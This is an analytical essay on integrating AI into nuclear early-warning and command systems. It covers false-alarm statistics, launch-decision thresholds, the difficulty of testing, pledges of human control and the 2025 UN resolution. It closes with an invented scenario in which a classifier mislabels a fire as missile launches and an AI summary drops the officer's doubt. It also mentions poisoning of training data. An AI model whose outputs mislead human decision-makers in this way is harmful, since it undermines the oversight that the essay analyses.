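| Arrangement (invented figures) | Real attacks reported, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
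|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | 98 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 98 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, with software that removes 90% of its false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

A small overlap between the two sensors' errors is enough to remove most of the benefit of using both. Even if a classifier removed nine out of ten false alarms from a single sensor, an alarm would still have only a 9% chance of being real. Keeping the sensors independent therefore matters more than making either of them somewhat more accurate.

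AI could weaken that independence. Lin argues that a program combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken NORAD's simulated attack of 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation produces the same readings as a real attack. Recognizing the error required looking outside the combined data. This matters for China, which probably lacks the American safeguard of two sensor types, according to Richter and Tom in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They report Chinese interest in combining data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. More kinds of sensor would help, but less so if one program interprets them all and its mistakes affect every reading.

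The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* points out that a statistical test weighing action against inaction needs this starting probability. If a crisis raised it from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same single sensor would be real 91% of the time. Officers are right to take a crisis into account, but the starting probability is a judgement of the adversary's intentions. A mistaken intelligence assessment, perhaps written with AI, could therefore make a false alarm look convincing.

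### When a warning justifies a launch

Even a 99% chance that an attack is real doesn't automatically justify firing. Call that probability p. If the alarm is false, launching causes a loss F compared with waiting. If the attack is real, waiting causes an extra loss M compared with launching. A leader who wants to keep the expected loss as small as possible should launch only if waiting has the larger expected loss:

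p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore:

p > F/(F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99% if launching on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack. An alarm from the single sensor in the example would justify a launch only if waiting during a real attack were about 100 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

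Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived a threshold of the same form in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). It applies to a country deciding whether to strike before its opponent does, and he called it the "critical risk". He warned that a country with a low critical risk could rationally attack on very ambiguous signs, "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

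His main remedy was weapons that are hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines. A country that can still retaliate after an attack loses less by waiting, so its M is smaller and its threshold higher. The opponent's threshold rises too, because striking first achieves less. Technology that exposes the submarines would have the opposite effect. Lin describes how an adversary might combine AI with advanced sensors to find them. Their owner would then have a reason to fire on weaker evidence, even if its own warning system was as good as before.

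Analysts disagree about how large M is for the United States. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the country would retaliate against a genuine attack anyway, so the option to fire early makes nuclear use more likely only when the alarm is false. This implies that M is close to zero, which would put the threshold near 100%. Falcone and colleagues cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. But surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, and Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a decision from a successor would be very difficult if the president died before acting.

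Falcone and colleagues would deal with this by changing the orders instead of the weapons. Under "decide under attack", which they credit to Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, the president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. The forces would carry it out even if he died, and he could cancel it if the warning proved false. He would then lose much less by waiting. They acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, provoke the order and then cut the president's communications. They reply that other channels would still be working, since no real missiles would have hit them. Even so, the forces would fire unless they heard from the president, so the ability to cancel is as important as the warning itself.

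The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it takes the chance of an attack as given. A country known to launch on warning might face fewer attacks. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that high alert may deter attacks but also makes an accidental launch more likely, so the best alert level depends on how the two probabilities compare. A leader choosing a policy in peacetime has to consider this tradeoff. Once an alarm has sounded, deterrence has either worked or failed, and the choice is closer to the one in the formula.

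### Whether the taboo allows a threshold

One way to include the taboo is to treat it as a large addition to F. Launching on a false alarm would kill people and invite retaliation, and it would also be a wrongful first use. Suppose that F would be nine times M without the taboo, which puts the threshold at 90%. If a leader's horror at first use multiplied F by eleven, the threshold would rise to 99%. Baum and colleagues treat the norm in roughly this way. In their model, a state uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so exceeds a threshold that depends partly on the strength of the norm.

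On this reading, the taboo requires very good evidence, but a reliable enough system could supply it. A leader could also override the taboo if waiting would be disastrous enough. Many Americans in the Iran survey seemed to reason this way, since their answers depended on how many soldiers a strike would save.

Tannenwald's definition of the taboo suggests a prohibition that allows no trade-offs. A leader who takes non-use for granted doesn't consider whether the current case is the one in a hundred where first use would be excusable. Since no sensor can provide certainty, such a leader would have to wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. The Canadian Pugwash Group recommends the same rule on practical grounds, because it would eliminate the risk of starting a war over a false warning.

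The prohibition makes more sense as a limit on what a leader may do than as an infinite F in the formula. If F were infinite, even the slightest chance of a wrongful launch would outweigh every other consideration, and a government couldn't keep any weapons ready to fire. A leader can obey a rule like "never launch before a nuclear weapon has exploded" even with a poor warning system. But a country with only a few vulnerable missiles might lose all of them while it waited.

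If the taboo only raises the threshold for launching nuclear weapons, better AI warning software could eventually make launch on warning acceptable. If the taboo is a prohibition, no improvement in the software could make it acceptable, although a reliable warning would still help officials protect the president and get bombers off the ground.

### The demand for zero error

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Deen, 2026) reports a firm stance at the United Nations that humans, not machines, must decide on nuclear use. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) proposes the principle that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". Even with stakes this high, the principle allows a classifier to make mistakes as long as something else catches them.

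A program that never raised an alarm would satisfy a literal ban on false alarms, but it would miss every attack. A ban on both false alarms and missed attacks would rule out AI, along with the radars, satellites and officers already in use. Even Saltini's more reasonable principle offers no guarantee, because several safeguards might fail together. Taken literally, "never" is an argument against keeping nuclear weapons ready to fire at all, with or without AI.

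There are still reasons to aim for zero. Small risks add up. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year becomes almost 1 in 10 over a century. Officials who accept one small risk may also be persuaded to accept a slightly larger one. An absolute limit is easier to defend, which is part of what makes the nuclear taboo useful.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a numerical limit instead. States would agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set a measurable target, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states barely met that target, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

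The approach comes from nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Such a target lets engineers decide how to meet it. The commission gives the example of a rule for skydivers that would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device should open it.

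Saltini and Pan would check whether a warning system meets such a target by drawing an event tree, which follows an initial fault through every safeguard that might stop it. Suppose software falsely reports an incoming missile once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct the error 1 time in 100, operators then fail to notice it 1 time in 100, and a president who receives the warning orders a launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000,000, which equals the limit. But if operators see only data that the software has already processed, they may miss half of the errors that get past the other systems. The risk would then be 1 in 200,000, or fifty times the limit.

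Saltini and Pan concede that these methods deal poorly with human behaviour and an organisation's safety culture. States might find that they can't confidently quantify the risk, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. Saltini and Pan still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

### Too few events to prove a low error rate

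Testing takes far longer to show that a system is extremely good than to expose a bad one. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of completing n independent tests without a false alarm is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a false alarm. For a rate below 1 in 1,000,000, they need about 3 million.

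Ordinary days can supply millions of readings, but most are nearly identical. The historical false alarms came from a rising moon, sunlight on clouds, a research rocket and a faulty chip. A million readings of an empty sky would reveal little about how software handles conditions like these. Testers can simulate unusual conditions, but only the ones they think of. A major software update also makes some earlier results irrelevant.

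There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there is no data from real ones. Test launches are a partial substitute. Falcone and colleagues warn that a program trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one, and that simulated attacks are only as good as the intelligence they are based on.

The overlap between two sensors' errors is especially hard to measure. To show that the second sensor in the earlier example repeats fewer than 1% of the first one's false alarms, testers would need about 300 false alarms from the first, none of them repeated by the second. That would take some 3 million assessments. Even a 1% overlap would leave half of the double alarms false, and if the overlap could be anything from zero to 10%, the chance that a double alarm is real could be anything from 9% to 99%. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of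 Nuclear Attack* calls such figures "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be thin. A cautious leader would use the low end of the range when deciding whether to fire.

Nobody can prove that the whole launch system would launch by accident less than once in 10 million years, because that would take about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. The world has had roughly 65 years of missile warning without a mistaken launch. By the same rule, that record shows only that the yearly risk is probably below about 1 in 22, though the true risk may be far smaller. Near misses add some information. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but did not estimate a probability from them because experts disagree about how close each one came to nuclear war.

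Forecasts of what leaders will do are even harder to test. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a model that estimates how China would respond if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan. The hypothetical model gives a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. To check the 10% figure, researchers would need to count the nuclear responses in many similar crises. A language model might also give a different figure when asked again.

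Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would use the model as only one input. He argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That may be right, but there are no data to test whether AI predicts better. Human planners' guesses are equally untested, but few people would mistake them for measured probabilities, as they might a model's estimate of 10%.

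### The case for a moratorium

The shortage of data is one of Saltini's main reasons for proposing a moratorium. Before a 2023 meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, she called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks, but not older rule-based automation, out of critical nuclear command and control systems. She illustrated the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029, in which an American model has correctly detected every previous test launch. It then falsely detects a barrage of Chinese missiles, possibly because of a submarine drill in unusual atmospheric conditions. An operator trusts the model because of its perfect record, and the United States retaliates.

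Saltini's other reasons are that these networks are opaque and that an adversary could corrupt their training data. She cites as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which encouraged scientists to develop other ways of checking weapons and helped bring about American support for a test-ban treaty. A pause on AI could similarly give states time to agree on what counts as safe.

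Saltini is less clear about when the pause would end. At one point she asks for the technology to be "fully explainable", which may never happen. Elsewhere she would accept substantial improvements in reliability and interpretability, or an agreed set of criteria for using the networks. Her 2025 paper no longer calls for a moratorium. It recommends risk thresholds and finds AI most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight.

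Lin doubts that states could verify any such agreement. Satellites can detect a missile silo, but even an on-site inspector can't tell what a computer does without examining the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise that code. Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that bringing AI into official arms talks too early could backfire, because states might refuse to discuss command and control until they received concessions on other weapons.

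These objections are strongest against a ban on technology that gives one side an advantage, such as AI for finding submarines. They are weaker against a moratorium on warning classifiers, because a government that fears its own classifier might report an attack that isn't happening has a reason not to use it, whatever its rivals do. Inspectors don't need to confirm that each government has complied.

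### The case for using AI to reduce errors

A more serious objection is that a moratorium would also preserve the errors of the existing system. People get tired and overlook evidence, some of which is easy to miss. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, re-examined the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. Software that keeps revising the probability of an attack could also treat silence as evidence. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that an algorithm might also find compelling evidence that an alert was false and advise restraint.

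SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI can improve strategic warning but warns that it creates new vulnerabilities. A fair assessment would therefore compare the whole system with and without the software. A classifier that makes some mistakes could still be worth having if it catches more mistakes than it adds. However, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information, in which case people might stop catching errors they catch now.

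The threshold formula suggests limiting the damage by letting software cast doubt on an alarm but not confirm one. Its worst mistake would then be dismissing a real attack, with a loss of M, rather than helping to cause a launch against an attack that isn't happening, with a loss of F. M is much smaller for a country with submarines that would survive. However, an enemy planning a real attack would try to make the software dismiss it, and the restriction would be a bad choice for a country whose forces might not survive.

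### Lin's principles

Lin proposes five principles rather than a ban or a single limit on errors. The first is that humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. He also advises governments to judge AI together with the forces it serves, not to rely on international agreements, and to restrain their own riskier uses. The last principle is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It could alert a human reviewer to warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons, or help confirm those people's identities from the way they walk.

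Lin uses six conditions to identify the less risky uses. Four concern stakes, time, clear results and isolated failures. The other two are that civilian companies are already working on something similar, and that an independent safeguard can prevent the worst consequences of a failure. He calls the conditions "incommensurate", meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, and suggests that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets.

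Counting how many conditions a system meets could mislead, however. A missile-warning classifier might meet four of the six, because companies already build image classifiers, radar can soon show whether it was right, crews can work without it, and a second sensor can contradict it. It would still fail the conditions on stakes and time, which matter most in a nuclear warning.

Following Lin's advice to consider the forces as well as the software would avoid much of the testing problem. He observes that a country without silo missiles would not need to launch them on warning, although he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. Removing the pressure to launch early would make every false alarm less dangerous, whether it came from AI, an older computer or a person, without anyone first having to prove an error rate of one in ten million.

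## What nuclear-armed states have promised about AI

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have said explicitly that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Most of the promises governments have made about AI in nuclear systems are only a sentence long, and no inspector checks whether they are kept. Lin advises governments not to rely on international agreements on the subject.

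### From an American sentence to a joint statement

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire worked for the commission and later at the White House, where he suggested in mid-2021 that the government publicly rule out using AI for these decisions. He told ChinaTalk that he remembers Pentagon officials reacting with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" In his account, the idea slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

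The review promises to keep a "human in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. According to Vaddi, this was the first such policy among the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers.

"Informing" is the hardest part of the promise to keep, because it extends the promise beyond the president's decision to the warnings and briefings that come before it. How far it extends depends on which actions are "critical", a term the sentence does not define. Suppose a classifier discards a radar track as a false alarm before any officer sees it. If that is a critical action, a person has to check every discarded track, and the software saves little time. If it isn't, the government can let software filter what the president hears about without breaking the promise.

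Britain and France adopted their own versions in the same year. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes them as promising "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions". The resolution describes this as their long-standing policy, which suggests that neither government had to change anything.

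All three are policy statements that a later government could withdraw. The Trump administration has kept the American one, at least in outline. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that nobody was considering a change.

Congress has also legislated on AI in nuclear operations. AI Frontiers lists section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 among the laws and agreements "prohibiting" fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but summarises the section as one that "calls for" a human in the loop, which sounds weaker than a prohibition. According to Vaddi's more detailed account of the defence legislation, Congress encouraged AI in supporting roles such as combining sensor data, told the Pentagon not to let it add risks to strategic forces, and referred to "positive human actions" in carrying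 out nuclear decisions. He thinks this phrase goes further than the other pledges because it suggests that the commanders who carry out an order, and not just the president who gives it, must act deliberately. An American law does not bind any other country, however, and Congress can amend it.

American officials spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, which rarely says anything about its nuclear policy. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi wouldn't call this an agreement, but both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which he considers a win by the standards of arms control between the two countries.

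| Who and when | What they promised | Legal force | Main undefined terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human in the loop for critical actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | National policy | "Critical", "in the loop" |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in the same kinds of action | National policy | "Critical", "control", "involvement" |
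| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements, no treaty | "Control", and where the decision begins |
| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | A call for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Domestic law | "In the loop" |

The joint statement is narrower than the earlier promises because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrote the whole briefing and the president then chose an option from it, both governments could say they had kept their promise.

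### How many states have promised

Statements of this kind are easy to confirm for only four of the nine nuclear-armed states. The General Assembly's resolution names the same four and urges others to make "similar explicit declarations". Some counts put the total at seven, which would have to include three of the remaining five: Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Whether the count can exceed four depends on what qualifies as a promise. Russia apparently kept an officer in the Perimeter chain, but that is a design choice in a secret system, which Russia could change without telling anyone, and not a public commitment. Russia and Pakistan explained their positions on the UN resolution without objecting to human control as such, but objecting to a resolution's text does not commit a government to anything. Including every favourable remark about human control would raise the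 count above four, but it would then measure diplomatic tone rather than commitments.

### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on UN disarmament debates. Klare (2025) describes it in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

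The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. This covers whole systems, whereas Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they carry them out. It did not ask states to keep AI out of these systems. The resolution is not legally binding.

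No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise several of their reasons:

- Russia said it was too early for the General Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves.
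- The United States, Britain and France said the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. China gave similar reasons for abstaining.
- Pakistan said the text neglected risks outside command and control, and the differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

The Western complaint is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. But the United States, Britain and France had promised something close to the resolution's main demand three years earlier, so they were probably objecting to the rest of it. The American government was also becoming more hostile to international rules on AI. In 2024 it voted for a broader resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, which it said risked leading to a "global governance regime", as Klare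 reports.

Mennesson and Harjani see the opposition as a sign that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that nuclear-armed states want to avoid. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more reserved, calling the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

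### What the meetings of 2026 produced

The five-yearly conference to review the NPT was another chance to turn the separate pledges into a shared one. It ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed outcome on AI.

In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, they asked governments to act now, with help from AI developers, to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The appeal does not bind any state, though it could make inaction more embarrassing for governments. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, spoke at a related assembly of laureates near Rome. He wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to discuss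 automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He would also require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI, with independent audits.

Reports like these would matter because the use of AI is growing alongside the promises. In his speech, published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data. Under the 2022 promise, some of that analysis might count as critical to informing the president, but outsiders cannot tell.

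The presidents of the United States and China met twice that autumn. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September summit in Washington. China said that "AI must be kept under human control", which resembles the 2024 sentence but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Because the results include no means of enforcement or verification, Lonergan suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation.

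A US-China incident channel could be useful if an AI system disrupted a nuclear warning network and each side suspected the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* called these "the real questions".

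The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview afterwards, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

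If Bessent's account is right, the promise now covers all major military action, including nuclear launches. It may also be weaker, because Bessent said that no major operation should begin without a human "being involved", and an officer who only presses a button would meet that standard. Until the two governments publish matching texts, the 2024 sentence remains their clearest commitment on nuclear use.

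### The evidence for the taboo

The nuclear taboo could have produced these promises in two ways. Officials may have felt that nuclear use is so wrong that only a person should decide on an exception. Or they may have expected other people to feel this way and to condemn any government that left the decision to a machine. T. V. Paul's account of non-use as a tradition would cover the second case.

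The most direct evidence comes from McGuire, who suggested the American commitment. His appeal to the record of non-use since 1945 sounds like the taboo, but he also gives practical reasons. He told ChinaTalk that crossing the barrier could open a "Pandora's box" of consequences, and that removing the president from the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. Someone with no moral objection to nuclear weapons could make both points. He was also speaking about five years after making the suggestion, when the subject had become far more prominent. Over time, people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

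Nuclear use is also the only area where American officials firmly insisted on human control. The United States has opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons. McGuire says he and his colleagues spent considerable time asking what else should remain under human control and found no other clear answer. This suggests that something about nuclear weapons made a difference, perhaps the taboo or simply the number of people a mistake would kill.

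The wording of these pledges provides little evidence for the taboo. None of them describes nuclear use as wrong, and none treats first use as worse than retaliation, although that distinction is central to the taboo. The American sentence covers decisions to "initiate" nuclear use, which implies that a president might properly make one. But this is only weak evidence against the taboo, because a government that relies on nuclear deterrence can hardly announce that using its own weapons would be unthinkable, whatever its officials believe.

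The American promise applies "in all cases", but McGuire limits his own claim to the first use of nuclear weapons. His interpretation is therefore closer to the taboo than the text is, because the prohibition Tannenwald describes also applies to first use. After that first use, however, a careful official might think there was little left to protect.

### Fear of accidents

The official record supports a more ordinary motive, which is to prevent accidents and miscalculation. According to Vaddi, the 2022 sentence appears in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation. The General Assembly's resolution refers twice to the risk of "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use", and mentions malfunctions, intrusions and misleading outputs. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, had already given a similar reason, warning of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation".

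Fear of accidents also explains why rivals would want promises from each other. McGuire points out that other countries' accident-prone systems are bad for the United States. The United States is somewhat safer if humans keep making China's launch decisions, even if the American president thinks the rest of China's nuclear policy is immoral.

However, someone worried mainly about accidents would pay the most attention to warning systems, where all five of the famous false alarms began. The American, British and French promises of 2022 cover these systems to some extent, because they include actions that inform a decision, but the 2024 joint statement with China doesn't. Fear of accidents therefore explains the 2022 promises better than the 2024 statement, unless the narrow wording was all that China would accept.

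The taboo and the fear of accidents can also be hard to separate, because an official may dread an accidental launch partly because it would be a terrible wrong. The two motives lead to different policies only if a machine turns out to be safer than a person.

### Whether leaders would ever have delegated the decision

AI Frontiers offers a simpler explanation, that Biden and Xi agreed easily because they would never have considered handing over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the obstacles it describes, such as the lack of training data, are technical and may not last, but it argues that the political obstacle is permanent. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgement and wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone start a nuclear war. A democratic leader who proposed handing over the decision would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even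 less willing to share power, and in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorise a launch.

AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about the military's priorities, but a government secretly building AI for nuclear decisions would be unlikely to publish requests for it.

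The wording of the pledges fits this explanation quite well. The United States promised to protect "decisions by the President", and Britain and France promised to protect "sovereign decisions". Both phrases are about who is in charge. A leader could accept all of these pledges and still believe that nuclear weapons are legitimate instruments of war.

But "never" is too strong. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, largely agrees with the argument but calls the Soviet Perimeter system a counterexample. Ford, who performed the duties of the under secretary of state for arms control in 2020, says the system was apparently designed to fire automatically. If he is right, Soviet leaders were willing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. If instead an officer in a bunker had to approve the launch, they still automated most of the steps leading to it.

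Perimeter may fit the argument, even though it was meant to take over when the leaders were dead or out of contact and had no authority left to protect. McGuire says the Russians built it because they didn't trust their people to use the weapons. On that view, the machine protected the leaders' authority against disobedient subordinates. Wanting control can therefore lead leaders to automate as well as to promise not to.

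Lowther and McGiffin's American version appeals to the same wish. A leader who feared dying before he could give an order might see choosing the responses in advance as a way to keep control of the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders might also automate a threat to make it more believable. In either case, a leader would have to accept the risk of a mistaken launch.

Xi could have kept sole authority over China's nuclear weapons without promising Biden that he would. His wish for control explains why he found the promise acceptable, but not why he made it.

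### A promise that cost very little

Ford calls the 2024 statement "low-hanging fruit". McGuire's recollection of the Pentagon's reaction supports this, because officials who couldn't see why anyone would automate the decision had no programme to defend. By giving up something it didn't want, the United States could reassure other countries and ask China to say the same. Vaddi considers it an achievement just to have got one sentence into two official accounts.

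The promises are also consistent with governments supporting human control mainly when it requires them to give up nothing. The American government made the broadest promise alone, and the version that included China was much narrower. When the General Assembly asked governments to extend human control to whole systems and explain publicly how they maintained it, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted yes, though they may have had other reasons, including dislike of the forum.

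Still, the statement may have required a concession from China, since two years seems a long time to spend on a statement that conceded nothing. The concession was probably breaking a habit of silence on nuclear policy, rather than giving up a plan to automate its weapons.

Keeping the promise could also put a state at a disadvantage in a war. Ford, a former official who considers the promise easy to make, would expect a government to break it once an all-out nuclear war had begun. At that point, the aim would be to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they could be fired, and speed would matter most. He sees "some logic" in fully autonomous AI nuclear warfighting under those conditions, though he acknowledges that it would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi said.

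The Pentagon's puzzlement can also be read as evidence for the taboo. Tannenwald says that people take a taboo for granted when it is most developed. Officials who found it strange even to mention a machine launching nuclear weapons might have been showing that attitude. They might also have thought the idea useless, and a person could ask "Why would anyone do that?" for either reason.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

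The promises are easiest to interpret when keeping them becomes inconvenient. Each motive, taken alone, would lead a government to react differently.

| Main motive | AI makes fewer warning errors than officers | Automating the launch brings a large military advantage | A general asks for authority to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise | No objection to the general as such |
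| Fear of accidents | May drop the promise | Keeps it if the risk of error is still high | Depends on how reliable the general is |
| Leader's authority | Keeps the promise | Keeps it while the leader can still give orders | Refuses |
| Low cost | Keeps it if doing so is still free | Drops the promise | No clear prediction |

The middle two columns would be the most informative. If AI became demonstrably better than officers at recognising an attack, and governments still refused to let it decide, fear of accidents could not be their only reason. If automation also offered a real advantage, they could not be refusing just because they gave up little by doing so. The remaining explanations would be the taboo and leaders' wish for authority. How a leader treated human subordinates would help to distinguish the two. A president who was willing to let generals launch but not a machine could hardly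 be guarding his personal authority.

The drafts of the 2022 review and the records of the talks with China would help answer this without waiting for a war, especially any earlier versions that mentioned first use or explained why the final text left out warning systems. McGuire and Vaddi describe only the American side, so their recollections reveal little about why China agreed. If officials discussed accidents at length but never raised the wrongness of nuclear use, the case for the taboo would be much weaker. But the governments may keep these records secret for decades, as happened with important papers on the American false alarms.

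Researchers could run a survey experiment much sooner. Officials would read about a computer that could order a strike expected to kill 100,000 people in a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. Some would read that the strike was nuclear and others that it was conventional, with the same death toll and no radioactive fallout in either case. The researchers would also vary whether the computer made more or fewer mistakes than human officers. If officials objected more strongly to the nuclear version even when the error rates were identical, concern about accidents could not explain the difference. The researchers could then ask the same officials whether a general should be allowed to order the strike.

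## What human control can and cannot prevent

If all nine nuclear-armed states promised to keep a person in charge of nuclear use and kept that promise, no program could launch a missile by itself. But the promise wouldn't guarantee that the person's information was true. A president who wrongly believed that missiles were coming could order a launch while in full control of the decision.

### How an error reaches the president

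In an invented case, fuel tanks explode at a Russian missile base during a tense week between the United States and Russia, and an American satellite detects several plumes of heat. The classifier's training data included no fire like this one, and it labels the plumes as four missile launches. The duty officer looks at the image and thinks the plumes are rising too slowly for missiles. She reports medium confidence in the threat and adds that a fire could explain the plumes.

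A language model condenses her report and thirty pages of intelligence into one page for the emergency conference. The page mentions four launches and medium confidence but leaves out the fire. It also repeats an assessment, written with AI two days earlier, that Russia may be preparing a limited strike. Another program compares the situation with the prepared plans and lists three American strikes of different sizes. The list does not include waiting for radar, and the president has about seven minutes.

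The classifier's mistake is the easiest to catch, because the officer can compare the label with the image. It is much harder to notice that the summary omits the officer's doubt, because a page that leaves out the fire looks just like one written on a day with no fire. To find the omission, an adviser would have to read the officer's original report, and the summary is meant to spare advisers that work. An adviser who read only "four launches, medium confidence" might think there was a 70% chance of an attack when the officer thought it was 30%.

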